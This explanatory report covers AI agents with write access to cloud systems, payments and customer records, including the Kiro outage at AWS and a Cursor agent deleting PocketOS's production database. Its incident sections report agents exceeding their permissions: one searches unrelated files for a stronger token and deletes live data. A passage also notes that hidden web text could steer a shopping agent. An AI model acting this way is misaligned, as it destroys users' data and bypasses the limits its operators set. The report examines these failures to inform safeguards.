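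Read-only access can still expose a lot of data. From 5 August 2026, customers could let the agent use any action in AWS's general read-only policy and also decrypt data. An agent with those permissions may be able to read the contents of a customer database but not alter them.

AWS's *What's new* and *Document history* show that write access came in stages. By December, AWS had begun calling the product AWS Ops Agent in its documentation.

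| Date in 2026 | What customers could now set up |
|---|---|
| 20 May | GitHub connections with read and write access |
| 25 August | "Directed actions", changes to AWS accounts and connected services at a person's request, off by default |
| 22 September | A private GitHub app that the customer owns, with a choice between read-only and read and write access |
| 19 November | One connection to all or part of a company's AWS accounts |
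| 20 November | More directed actions in GitHub, GitLab, Azure DevOps, ServiceNow and PagerDuty |
| 2 December | Repair plans that run one stage at a time and that a person can stop or roll back |

Write access to GitHub had been possible since May. Since the September release, customers explicitly choose the level of access when they create the app, and the customer's administrators can manage the app in GitHub because the customer owns it. Where merged code goes live automatically, an agent with write access to GitHub may be able to change the running service without any AWS permission.

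### A broad role and a narrow approval

For directed actions, the customer adds a second, more powerful role. AWS's standard policy for this role, *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), allows every action on every resource in the account, except those in nine groups of services that mainly handle accounts, identities and permissions. On its own, the policy would allow the agent to delete every database in the account.

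In practice the agent can do far less. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, tested the feature three days after its release and described the limits around the role. A person has to approve each change. AWS then issues temporary credentials that cover only the approved operation and the resources it affects, and the operation must be on a list that AWS maintains. The agent also refuses to delete resources such as servers and databases, or to pass a role to another service, which could give it wider access indirectly. Approval does not override these refusals. (A later section covers a deletion involving another Amazon agent, Kiro.)

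Takayama broke a demonstration system in two ways and asked the agent to carry out its own repair plans. The first repair required a new firewall rule for a database. The role allowed this, but AWS's list did not include the operation, so the agent could not add the rule. The second required a new network route. The agent asked for approval, Takayama gave it, and the application recovered. The test covered only two faults, but it confirms that the policy document overstates what the agent could do in August.

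AWS says the role is "not a standing grant". The role stays in the account until the customer removes it, and the setting that enables directed actions stays on, but the permission to make a particular change ends after each use. By contrast, the account of a Privileged Azure agent in autonomous mode can make changes at any hour without anyone making a new decision.

Amazon sets much of the limit on what an agent can do in AWS. If AWS adds operations to its list, an agent with the standard role can do more without any change by the customer. A customer who wants a fixed limit can write a narrower policy for the role, since an operation that the role forbids will fail even after approval.

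Approving every change also takes time, and the studies of coding agents found that people who get many requests may stop reading them. AWS records each directed action under the name of the person who approved it, which at least makes someone accountable. At its re:Invent conference on 1 December 2026, the company previewed Greenlight, a service for all kinds of agents that could reduce the need for such approvals. Wheatley reports in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (2026) that customers write rules for their agents, and the service uses mathematical logic to prove that the agents will stay within them. The proof covers only the rule as written, so the pricing agent's run of small cuts, each within the shop's limit, would still be allowed.

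## Two deletions of production systems, at Amazon and PocketOS

According to the Financial Times, AWS engineers let Amazon's agent Kiro work on a live system in December 2025, and it decided to delete the system's environment. In April 2026, a coding agent from Cursor deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The ban on AWS DevOps Agent deleting servers and databases came eight months after the deletion at AWS.

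Each deletion affected production, the live system that customers use, and started a public argument over whether to blame the agent or the permissions it had.

### Kiro and AWS Cost Explorer

Amazon launched Kiro, a coding agent, in July 2025. It sells subscriptions to Kiro and also wants its own staff to use it. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* mentions an internal goal of 80% weekly use.

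The Financial Times published its report on 20 February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to a summary in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers allowed Kiro to make some changes to a live system in mid-December 2025. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which means removing the resources and settings that a service runs on and building them again. The interruption lasted 13 hours. It affected AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. (A region is a group of data centres, and AWS has 39 of them.)

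Rebuilding from scratch is an ordinary way to repair a test environment, since no customers depend on it. Rebuilding a live service this way can cause an outage that lasts until the new environment works.

AWS normally required a second person to approve such a change, but the newspaper reported that the engineers did not need that approval in this case. It also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person running them and gave the tools that person's permissions. Kiro could therefore do whatever the engineer could, much like an agent working in a person's signed-in browser session.

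In a public rebuttal, Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro requests authorisation by default before acting. It called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. Afterwards, the company introduced safeguards including staff training and mandatory peer review for production access.

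Amazon employees told the Financial Times about a second disruption involving Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's coding assistants. A senior AWS employee said there had been at least two production outages and that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without stepping in. The employee called the outages small but "entirely foreseeable".

Amazon first said that the second event had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. In its rebuttal, the company then called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later clarified to GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere within Amazon.

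### Where the two accounts of Kiro conflict

The two accounts of the December outage are mostly compatible. In its statements, Amazon does not deny that Kiro made the change or that it chose to delete the environment. It calls the event brief but does not give a duration. Based on the published facts, the outage required both Kiro's decision to delete the environment and a misconfigured role that allowed the deletion.

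The accounts of the second event conflict only about where it happened. Amazon's denial covers AWS but doesn't rule out that an agent caused trouble elsewhere in the company. An AWS employee could well have known about an outage outside AWS and counted it.

Amazon and the newspaper also differ over whether Kiro's access was a mistake. Amazon says that someone had configured one role wrongly, while the newspaper says that agents routinely got the operator's permissions. A flyingpenguin blog post, *AWS in Panic Mode to Coverup AI Caused Outage*, argues that giving agents these permissions was a design choice, so Amazon cannot call it a misconfiguration. Both accounts may be partly right, since an engineer's role could have been too broad and Kiro would then have received the excess permissions through the usual practice. However, the remedy suggests that the problem went beyond one role. Amazon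 made peer review mandatory, which implies that some routes to production had not required it.

Neither account explains what happened to Kiro's request for authorisation. If the default setting was on, a person presumably approved the deletion, perhaps out of habit, as people do in studies of permission prompts. If it was off, someone had chosen to let the agent work without asking. The senior employee's description fits the second possibility better.

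A later dispute was about outages on Amazon's shopping site in March 2026. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that an internal document first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that someone removed the reference before a meeting about the incidents. Amazon replied that only one of the outages involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer bad advice based on an outdated internal wiki. If that is correct, a person made the faulty change, and the case provides little evidence about agents' own access.

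### PocketOS and the token for web domains

PocketOS rented its servers from Railway, a cloud provider. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion in a long post on X on Saturday 25 April 2026. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a Cursor agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing. Events then went as follows:

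1. The agent ran into a credential mismatch in staging.
2. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, which is a unit of storage at Railway.
3. It looked for a credential that would let it do so and found a token in a file unrelated to its task.
4. It sent Railway one command with that token. Railway deleted the volume, which held the production database, without asking for confirmation.

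The deletion took nine seconds. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he writes that Railway did not warn him during the sign-up process that the token could also delete volumes. The backups were lost too, because Railway kept them in the same volume. The newest backup that PocketOS could restore was three months old.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

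Crane wrote his post 30 hours after the deletion, and news reports often mistake that figure for the length of the outage. When he posted it, PocketOS was already running again on the old backup, with large gaps in its data, and Railway could not yet tell him whether it could recover the rest. The recovery took two days, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway restored the data on Sunday, within 30 minutes of its chief executive, Jake Cooper, contacting Crane.

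The deletion took place on 24 April, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* listing, although several reports date it to 25 April. In a post on 25 April, Crane wrote that it had happened "yesterday afternoon", and elsewhere in the post he placed it on a Friday and on the day after 23 April.

### What Railway confirmed and what it changed

Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume, and that Railway's programming interface (API) carried out the command at once, with no way to undo it.

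Abdelwahab's account of the backups differs from Crane's. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable, and Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. PocketOS had all its data back by the end of the weekend, so the lasting harm came from two days without it.

Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about Railway's tokens. Crane writes that every token in effect gave unrestricted access. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, including tokens for a single project or environment, and says that PocketOS's token was the broadest kind, which covered the whole account. But Abdelwahab concedes that Railway didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required.

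A narrower token might not have saved the database. Project and environment tokens limit where they can be used, and Abdelwahab mentions control over particular actions only for outside apps that users log in to through Railway. If Crane's domains belonged to the production environment, a token restricted to that environment could probably still have deleted the production volume.

Railway changed its API so that deletions take effect after 48 hours and customers can undo them until then. Its website already worked this way. Railway also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to review how customers create tokens. In September 2026, Railway's *Changelog #0306* (2026) announced a command that connects agents to the platform through a developer's existing login. Developers who use it don't need to keep a separate token in a file, but the agent's access still derives from a person's access.

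Crane is the main source for the rest of the story, including the nine seconds, the credential mismatch and the agent's instructions. He wrote the post during the crisis, after contacting lawyers, and had reason to stress the vendors' failings. The post is also inconsistent in one place, since Crane quotes a reply from Cooper and later complains that Cooper has not responded publicly.

The most widely quoted part of the post is the agent's "confession", in which it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. This is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model asked to explain a mistake writes new text that may not match what led to the action. The safety rule that the agent admitted breaking forbade destructive commands in git, the software that tracks versions of code. Deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so the agent broke the spirit of the rule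 but not its wording. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), which reconstructs the incident from public reports, notes that matched records of the prompts, the agent's plan, its tool calls and the credentials would strengthen the evidence.

### The access involved

| Question | Kiro at AWS | Cursor's agent at PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| What could the agent change? | At least the environment behind Cost Explorer in one region | Anything in the company's Railway account |
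| Under whose identity did it act? | The engineer's | The account holder's, through a token meant for domains |
| For how long? | Amazon has not said how long the role had been too broad | Until someone revoked the token |
| What waited for approval? | Kiro's own prompts, if they were on; no second person | Nothing at Railway |
| Had anyone meant the agent to have this access? | Yes, though the role was broader than expected | No |
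| Who could withdraw it? | AWS administrators | PocketOS, by revoking the token |

AWS let Kiro work with an engineer's permissions, whereas nobody at PocketOS gave the agent the token. The agent found it, according to both Crane's account and Railway's own, although Cooper told ABC News that the customer's AI had been "granted" a fully permissioned token. A list of PocketOS's agents and their assigned roles would not have included this access. A complete list would have to cover every credential in every file an agent can read.

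In both cases, the people responsible did not know how much the credential allowed, and they would not have found out through daily work. Administrators widen a token's permissions when someone gets an error for lack of access, but excess permissions cause no errors and can go unnoticed for years. Permissions therefore tend to grow, and people may first discover an excess when an agent uses it.

Knowing an agent's permissions isn't always enough to prevent damage. Nolan describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev let Claude Code update a website from a new laptop. Because of a set-up mistake, the automation treated the live system as duplicates that were safe to remove, and it destroyed the live site and years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS. He blamed himself for letting the agent both prepare and run the changes, which had removed the checks that should have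 stopped the deletion.

### The agent or the access controls

The argument for blaming access controls is that a properly limited role stops a deletion no matter who or what attempts it. An Azure SRE Agent with Reader access, for example, would have received an error. People with too much access also destroy live systems. *A Backup You Haven't Restored Is Just a Hypothesis* (Tokar, 2026) recounts how a GitLab engineer trying to rebuild a standby database in 2017 deleted the live one. Several of GitLab's backup systems failed, and the company recovered using a six-hour-old copy made for staging. Kashif Nazir, a software architect quoted in LeadDev's *High-profile AWS outages highlight the risks of AI agents* (2026), considers badly chosen permissions a scarier problem than insecure AI-written code.

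Better controls could have prevented the deletions, but the agents' choices also mattered. Crane's token did no reported harm until an agent found it. An ordinary script that meets a credential error stops or repeats the same step, rather than searching unrelated files for a stronger key and then deleting a disk. Amazon's claim that any developer tool could have caused its outage may hold for the misconfigured role, but a similar claim about PocketOS would be hard to defend. Abdelwahab, whose company had good reason to stress the customer's token, accepts that nobody told the agent to delete a database and that it treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing something else.

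Railway's safeguards also show how an adequate control can become inadequate when agents start using a system. People using the website could undo a deletion for 48 hours. The API had no such delay, and Abdelwahab explains that automated build programs relied on it to carry out requests immediately. Developers had decided in advance what those programs would run. The Cursor agent used the same API but chose its actions as it went, so it could make mistakes as a person could, without the 48-hour undo period.

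Some commenters blamed PocketOS itself. In sungkhum's Railway forum thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one reply said that customers should be fine if they don't leave a production key in a random file. Crane blames Cursor and Railway, but his main remedy also concerns access. He argues that written instructions to a model are only advice, and that the API and token system must enforce the limits.

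Crane is right that enforced limits are the more dependable remedy, because they work even when nobody has foreseen what a model will do. But they cannot replace good judgement by the agent. An agent that repairs live systems needs permission to change them, and a role broad enough for useful repairs will usually also allow some harmful changes.

For many jobs, an agent needs very little of this power. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms for the team that runs Kiro's servers. The agent has read-only access to the team's AWS accounts, and reads make up 96.9% of its tool calls. In one case, it posted a diagnosis less than 14 minutes after a 2:33 a.m. alarm, and the on-call engineer decided what to do.

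### How often agents delete things

The two incidents cannot show whether agents fail more often than people. That comparison would require knowing how many tasks agents and people had each carried out with similar access, and how many of those tasks ended badly. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but its public statements include no figures.

Collections of incidents have the same gap. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogues 199 incidents, 67 of which involved coding agents. In 27 of the 199, an agent took a high-impact action where a human process would have required a confirmation, a limit or narrower permission. The catalogue does not count tasks that went well, and coding agents may be the largest group in it because many developers use them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) likewise finds no controlled comparison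 of safeguards in the incident reports it reviews.

Experiments can separate the effect of permissions from the effect of an agent's choices. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) gives an agent database jobs, such as dealing with a disk that is 95% full, under different permissions. In one task, the agent can come across a credential more powerful than its own, as happened at PocketOS. Because researchers choose the hazards in such tests, the tests can't measure how often those hazards arise in practice.

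Published incidents also leave out cases where dangerous access happened to do no damage. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers on one team who had turned off approval for individual commands, on machines with credentials that could reach production databases. Two of their agents deleted tables in production. The developers had just created these temporary tables and meant to rebuild them, so the company lost nothing and recorded no security incident.

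## Payment credentials for agents

The PocketOS token could delete a database because nobody had limited it to managing web domains. Card networks are building payment credentials for agents, and they want each credential to work only for a particular agent, amount and shop.

### How a card payment works

When a customer buys a £50 spade from the garden-tool shop's website, the shop sends the card details and the amount to its acquirer, the bank or payment company that handles its card sales. The acquirer forwards them through a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the issuer, the bank that gave the customer the card. The issuer checks that the customer has enough money or credit and that the purchase does not look fraudulent. Its approval, called authorisation, usually takes a second or two and moves no money. At settlement, often a day or two later, the issuer pays the acquirer,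 which pays the shop. A customer who never receives the spade can ask the issuer for a reversal of the payment, called a chargeback.

A card number works much like an API key. Anyone who has the number, expiry date and security code can try them at any online shop until the issuer cancels the card. An agent that stores these details has standing access to the customer's whole credit limit.

Phones and online shops already reduce this risk with payment tokens. A payment token is a substitute card number that the network can restrict and match to the real card. (In earlier sections, "token" means something that lets software log in to a system.) In PYMNTS's *Visa Maps a Path to Agentic Commerce That Feels Familiar — and Safe*, Visa executive Rubail Birwadker argued that a payment token could also carry an agent's permissions and spending controls. Visa had tens of billions of payment tokens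 in operation at the time.

### A token for one agent

Visa and Mastercard announced payment systems for agents in April 2025. With Visa Intelligent Commerce, each payment token belongs to a particular agent and works only for purchases that agent makes on the user's behalf. The company that runs the agent must also register with Visa, which checks the agent's digital signature when the agent requests payment details.

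According to Visa's instructions for developers, the user sets up each card once:

1. The user enters the card details in the agent's app.
2. Visa gives the agent's company a token, and the company keeps that instead of the card number.
3. The issuer may ask the user to prove who they are, for example with a code sent by text message or through the bank's own app.
4. The user creates a passkey, a cryptographic key that stays on their phone or computer and that they unlock with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN.

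If the passkey step fails, the agent cannot set up a purchase unless Visa has specifically approved its company to work without one.

The token identifies the agent. A separate payment instruction, which the agent sends to Visa after the user approves it, sets the spending limit and purpose. Examples in Visa's *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* include a pair of black running shoes for up to $150 and a morning flight from Austin to Chicago for up to $350.

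Mastercard's Agent Pay also gives agents tokens in place of card numbers. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that the company wants agents to use tokenised versions of the cards people have already chosen, so that the cards' existing rewards and controls still apply.

### From the instruction to settlement

Suppose a customer with a Visa card asks an agent to find a spade for no more than £60. The purchase would follow the steps that Visa describes for an invented cardholder, Julie, who buys shoes:

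1. The agent suggests the garden-tool shop's £50 spade, and the customer chooses it.
2. The customer approves the purchase with the passkey. **This is where consent is given**, and the agent sends Visa the approved instruction.
3. The agent asks Visa for payment credentials for £50 at this shop. Visa checks that the request matches the instruction.
4. The agent passes the credentials to the shop, either by filling in the ordinary checkout form or through a direct connection.
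5. The shop's acquirer sends the authorisation request. Visa compares it with what the agent asked for, and the issuer approves or declines the payment.
6. Settlement works as it does for any other card purchase, and Visa notifies the agent of the outcome.

If the shop tried to charge £500, the request would fail the comparison in step 5. Matching the shop is harder than matching the amount, because the agent may know the shop by its website while the acquirer uses its own identifier. Visa notes that the system needs a way to link the two.

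In Julie's case, one approval covers one purchase. *Agentic Credentials for Purchases*, a guide from Basis Theory, which stores card data for other businesses, describes the same pattern. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, which launched on 13 November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa as partners, also requires a new approval for each purchase. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026), a user who has enrolled a card sees what the agent wants to buy, the price and which card will be charged, then confirms the order with Face ID or a similar check. The network supplies a payment token only after the user confirms.

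This resembles the directed actions of AWS DevOps Agent. The enrolled card stays in place, like the agent's role at AWS, but the permission to act covers a single operation.

One approval can also cover many purchases. When Visa launched its system, VentureBeat gave weekly groceries as an example of what a user might delegate. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses signed records called mandates. According to VentureBeat, these can authorise an agent to make a purchase later, when the user is not there. OpenAI expects users will eventually hand over purchases entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods that they approve in advance. An agent with such an approval would have standing access to the customer's money within those limits.

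### x402, for payments between programs

Card payments suit purchases of ordinary size but are poorly suited to very small ones. Sellers often pay a fixed fee of around 30 cents on each online card payment, while a program that buys a single database lookup may owe only a few cents.

The engineers who built the web reserved status code 402, "Payment Required", for such payments in 1997. It went largely unused until May 2025, when the x402 protocol launched. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, and Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, developed x402, and the Linux Foundation now oversees it.

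Suppose the shop's pricing agent requests a competitor's latest prices from a data provider. The provider's server replies with code 402, a price and an address to pay. The agent's software signs a payment from a digital wallet and repeats the request with the payment attached. The server checks the payment, has it recorded on a blockchain and returns the data. The payment is usually in a stablecoin, a digital token designed to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar.

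The credential here is the key that signs payments from the wallet. Anyone who holds it can spend the balance, so the safest way to limit losses is to keep little money in the wallet.

| Question | ChatGPT Wallet | Card token with limits set in advance | x402 wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can the agent spend? | The total the user has approved | Anything within the limits | The balance, unless its software sets a lower limit |
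| Under whose identity does it pay? | The user's, through a token | The user's, through a token | The wallet's own address |
| For how long? | One purchase, though the card stays enrolled | Until the limits expire or the user cancels them | Until the money runs out or the owner moves it |
| What waits for approval? | Every purchase | At most, purchases outside the limits | Nothing, unless the owner adds a check |
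| Who can stop it? | The user, OpenAI, the network or the issuer | The user, the agent's company, the network or the issuer | Mainly the owner, by moving the money |

*Agentic Payments from the Ground Up*, a study that Visa funded and conducted with the data firm Artemis, measured how much programs use x402. Visa's summary reports about $15.0 million in "adjusted volume" over 109.6 million transactions from launch to 21 April 2026, which works out to about 14 cents per transaction.

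The same summary gives the average as "a fraction of a cent", but its own totals imply a higher figure. The typical payment may be that small if a few large ones raise the average, but the summary gives no median. It gives the same average for the Machine Payments Protocol, a newer system from Stripe and Tempo. That protocol settled about $25,000 over 115,000 transactions in its first few weeks, an average of about 22 cents.

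The adjusted totals leave out test payments and wash activity, in which someone pays themselves to make a system look busy. Artemis can exclude only the cases it identifies, so some may remain. The count also includes payments from any program that uses x402, whether or not a language model chose the purchase. Even without these caveats, the number is small for a payment system. Visa's network handles 109.6 million transactions in about three and a half hours.

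### Systems built and payments made

Visa (2025) announced in December that its partners had completed "hundreds" of controlled, real-world transactions started by agents. More than 100 partners were working with the company, over 30 were building in its test environment, and over 20 agents and companies that support them were connecting directly. One pilot let an agent with Consumer Reports' product recommendations buy Bose headphones. Visa predicted that millions of consumers would use agents to complete purchases by the 2026 holiday season.

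By September, Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, was more cautious. He said people were shopping with AI but not yet letting agents control the payment, according to PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* (2026).

On an earnings call in late October, Visa reported nearly 50 AI partners in production and expected the number to double in the coming months. *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) quotes McInerney as expecting agent payments to remain "very small" compared with the rest of the business over the next four quarters. Visa processed 281 billion transactions in the year but did not disclose how many came from agents.

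The first figures from the holiday season are also small. The payment processor Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday, according to New York Times reporting cited in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026). That is 0.05% of the $40 billion Stripe processed over the same days of 2025, and agents' share would be lower if Stripe's business has grown since. Stripe's head of economic research, Ernie Tedeschi, called agent shopping a "three-month-old technology" and said its users seem to be coming back.

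The fraud-prevention company Forter reports in *Agentic BFCM* (2026) that it counted 197 times as many agent orders as in the 2025 peak season. Their average value was $218, compared with $98 for direct purchases. Forter doesn't give the number of orders, however, so the starting figure may have been small. A rise from 50 orders to 9,850, for example, would also be a 197-fold increase.

Combining the two sources gives a rough check of Visa's forecast. At $218 each, Stripe's $20 million comes to about 92,000 orders. For even one million people to have bought through agents that weekend, other processors would have had to handle roughly ten times as many orders as Stripe. The forecast of "millions" looks too high, even though some agent orders probably escape detection and the forecast could include people who had used an agent earlier in the year.

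In July, Mastercard cited research with a higher estimate, that agents mediate 0.4% of the world's online purchases by number and 0.2% by value. Those figures imply that the average agent purchase is half the usual size, whereas Forter finds that it is more than twice the size of a direct one. The research Mastercard cited may therefore count different purchases, perhaps including some where an agent helped but a person paid.

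Most of the agent orders that Forter sees also bypass the new checkout protocols. In the week of 23 November, 80% went through shops' ordinary web pages, where the agent fills in the forms as a person would. That share was 15% in early September, before Meta introduced its Muse agent, which now places about half of the orders. These figures do not show how many of the agents used a payment token, since an agent can type either a token or a card number into a form.

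Even an agent with a valid token may be unable to buy. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* that Amazon stops agents from buying on its site and that United Airlines plans to block them from booking tickets. Fraud systems can also mistake a legitimate agent for a criminal's bot. ChatGPT Wallet could reach a large audience, but so far it is open only to US adults who pay for the Pro subscription.

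Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle transactions.

Visa expects business payments, especially automatic payment of invoices, to be among the first uses to succeed commercially. One of its 2025 pilots was with Ramp, which automates bill payment for companies. Invoices suit agents because a company often pays the same suppliers repeatedly and can check each bill against an order. They are also more likely than shopping to lead to standing access, since requiring a manager's fingerprint for every invoice would remove much of the benefit. PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026) describes the networks as competing to control the rules for what such agents may pay.

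### What tokens and limits can prevent

Card networks argue that people can delegate payments safely if the agent never holds the real card number. A thief who copied the credentials for a £50 spade could not use them to buy a £900 laptop at another shop. The issuer still decides on every payment, and a customer can remove the agent's token without replacing the card. The approval also leaves a record of what the customer allowed. Sherri Haymond, a Mastercard executive, said that a purchase by an agent "should strengthen, not bypass, the trust built into payments".

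Narrow credentials protect well against theft and overcharging, but they do less about an agent that buys the wrong thing. In autumn 2026, Visa had 22 personal agents shop for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, with 15 shopping trips each. Wahba reports that only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Some agents did not ask obvious questions, such as whether the television had to work with a games console. An unsuitable television can cost less than the spending limit and come from an approved shop, so the purchase would pass every payment check.

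A customer who reviews an order before paying may catch the agent's mistake, but if the agent can buy without review within limits set in advance, nobody may notice until the parcel arrives. The kind of limit also matters, because a £60 cap on each purchase doesn't limit the month's total spending.

Tokens also protect only the people who use them. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reports that US banks have found agents inside customers' online accounts, often because the customers had shared their usernames and passwords. An agent that logs in this way may be able to do anything the customer can do online, including transferring money, and the card network's limits do not apply. JPMorgan and Schwab are blocking agents.

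### Liability and disputes

Some banks have moved the risk to customers. Major US banks have warned customers that they could be liable for AI mistakes, according to *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (Michelle, 2026). A blog post, *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026), reports that Citi, PNC and Citizens hold customers liable for what agents do with their accounts. *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams* (Revell, 2026) reports an earlier warning from a coalition of global banks that agent shopping could outpace consumer protections and expose card details. Banks have an interest in making these warnings because they often bear the cost of card fraud.

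ChatGPT Wallet keeps a card's existing protections for eligible disputes, such as a defective item. A wrong choice by the agent is harder to dispute. If the shop delivers exactly what the agent ordered, the shop has done nothing wrong, and the record of the customer's approval may count against the customer. According to Visa's developer guide, a passkey check can make a payment eligible for a "liability shift", which in card payments generally means that the issuer rather than the shop bears the loss from fraud. This shift does not determine who pays for an agent's bad judgement.

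Responsibility is harder to assign when the customer has approved only a limit. Hidden text on a shop's web page could lead the agent to buy an overpriced product, and the payment would still be within the rules. According to Visa's summary of the Artemis study, the customer, the company running the agent, the model's developer or the shop might have to answer for such a purchase, and existing law was not written for this kind of delegation.

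A chargeback depends on a clear order that someone can examine. Agents may make thousands of payments an hour, some of them to agents that pay other agents, and Visa acknowledges that there is no settled way to reverse a payment that goes wrong in such a chain. The pricing agent pays through x402, so no card issuer is involved. If the competitor's prices turn out to be false, the shop can ask the data provider to refund its 14 cents, but no bank can reverse the payment.

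## Agents in customer records and customer service

When a customer wants to return a £50 spade to a garden-tool shop, someone has to find the order, check the return against the shop's rules and refund the money. Many companies now give part of this work to an AI agent connected to their customer relationship management (CRM) system, the database where a company keeps information about its customers. Salesforce and HubSpot, which both sell CRM systems, now also sell agents to work in them.

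### What a customer record holds and what an agent can change

A CRM system sorts its data into types of record. In Salesforce, an account is usually a customer organisation, an opportunity is a potential sale, a case is a customer's question or complaint, and a user is someone with a login. These records can hold phone numbers, past orders, contract values and everything a customer has written to the support team.

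An agent that explains how long delivery takes needs only the shop's help pages. To tell a customer where a parcel is, it has to read that customer's record. To change anything, it needs write access, and the harm from a mistake depends on the action. Staff can correct a wrongly edited address, though a parcel may already be on its way there. The shop may struggle to recover a mistaken refund. If the agent changes a booking by mistake, another customer may take the old slot. Closing an account may delete the history that staff would need to reopen it.

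The cosmetics company L'Oréal separates read access from write access. According to PYMNTS's *L'Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026), an agent on the YSL Beauty and Kiehl's websites verifies shoppers, looks up live tracking data and answers order questions without a human, using only wording the company has approved in advance. A human adviser has to request discount codes, which cost the company money. The adviser types a prompt and the AI generates the code in about a minute, a job that used to take 10 minutes and about 15 screens.

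Some changes also happen outside the CRM system. For example, a payment company sends the refund, so the agent needs a credential for that company's system too.

A customer service agent's account may be able to open every customer's record, but the customer in the chat should be able to see and change only their own. If only the harness checks who the customer is, a fault in it could expose other people's records.

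### HubSpot Breeze and the limits of default approval

HubSpot's Breeze agents are one of three case studies by Staufer and colleagues, whose index draws on public documents up to the end of 2025. A business builds a Breeze agent by filling in the blanks of a ready-made prompt, without writing code. The agent's actions need approval by default, but the business can change this while building the agent.

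An agent can also start automatically when an event occurs, such as a change to a record. Agents that start this way can work in the background without approval. Staufer and colleagues put them at the observer level, the highest of the five levels of autonomy.

Suppose the garden-tool shop uses Breeze. An employee asks one agent to correct a customer's phone number, and the agent waits for the employee to approve the change. Another agent updates the record whenever a customer submits the contact form, even at 3 a.m. when nobody is watching. Both agents have the same write access. A manager who knew only the default setting might think a person checks every edit.

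Tool permissions and user roles limit which tools either agent can use and which records it can reach, but they do not check whether an edit is correct. HubSpot also uses PurpleLlama, a set of protective tools for language models. It hired a security firm to try to break into the product but has not published the firm's methods or results.

Staufer and colleagues describe Breeze's focus on a company's own databases and tools as a natural sandbox that limits its effect on the outside world. This limit is more reassuring when an agent sorts sales leads than when other software acts on the records it edits. If a shop's system stops deliveries to any customer marked "cancelled", marking a customer that way by mistake affects them the same day.

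Breeze is one of four products in the index with no documented way to stop an agent that is already running. A business could presumably remove the agent's tools or turn off the event that starts it, but neither step is certain to stop a job in progress. Responsibility is also split between HubSpot, which cannot foresee every way a business will use an agent, and the business, which cannot inspect the OpenAI model that the software selects automatically.

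The case study does not count the businesses that let Breeze agents run without approval, or the records those agents change.

### Agentforce at Kogan.com

The heaviest user of Salesforce's agent platform, Agentforce, in Australia and New Zealand is Kogan.com, an online retailer whose products range from televisions to insurance. Kogan's agent went live in March 2026, according to Salesforce's *How Kogan.com Automated 67% of Customer Inquiries and Tripled Resolution*. Before that, Kogan handled customer service entirely through web forms and email.

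About 60% of Kogan's incoming requests are from customers asking where their order is. The agent can look this up, cancel an order or change the delivery address. If a customer has not logged in, a separate sub-agent works only on getting them to log in. When the agent cannot resolve a request, it passes it to a person with a summary of the conversation. If the wait is longer than 15 minutes, the agent offers to open a case and have someone call back.

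The most elaborate task is handling a television return, which takes the agent seven steps, including finding the order, checking for a duplicate case, collecting photos and deciding whether the television qualifies. In the last step, the agent creates a return case. Kogan enforces the sequence with Agent Script, Salesforce's language for fixing the order of an agent's actions.

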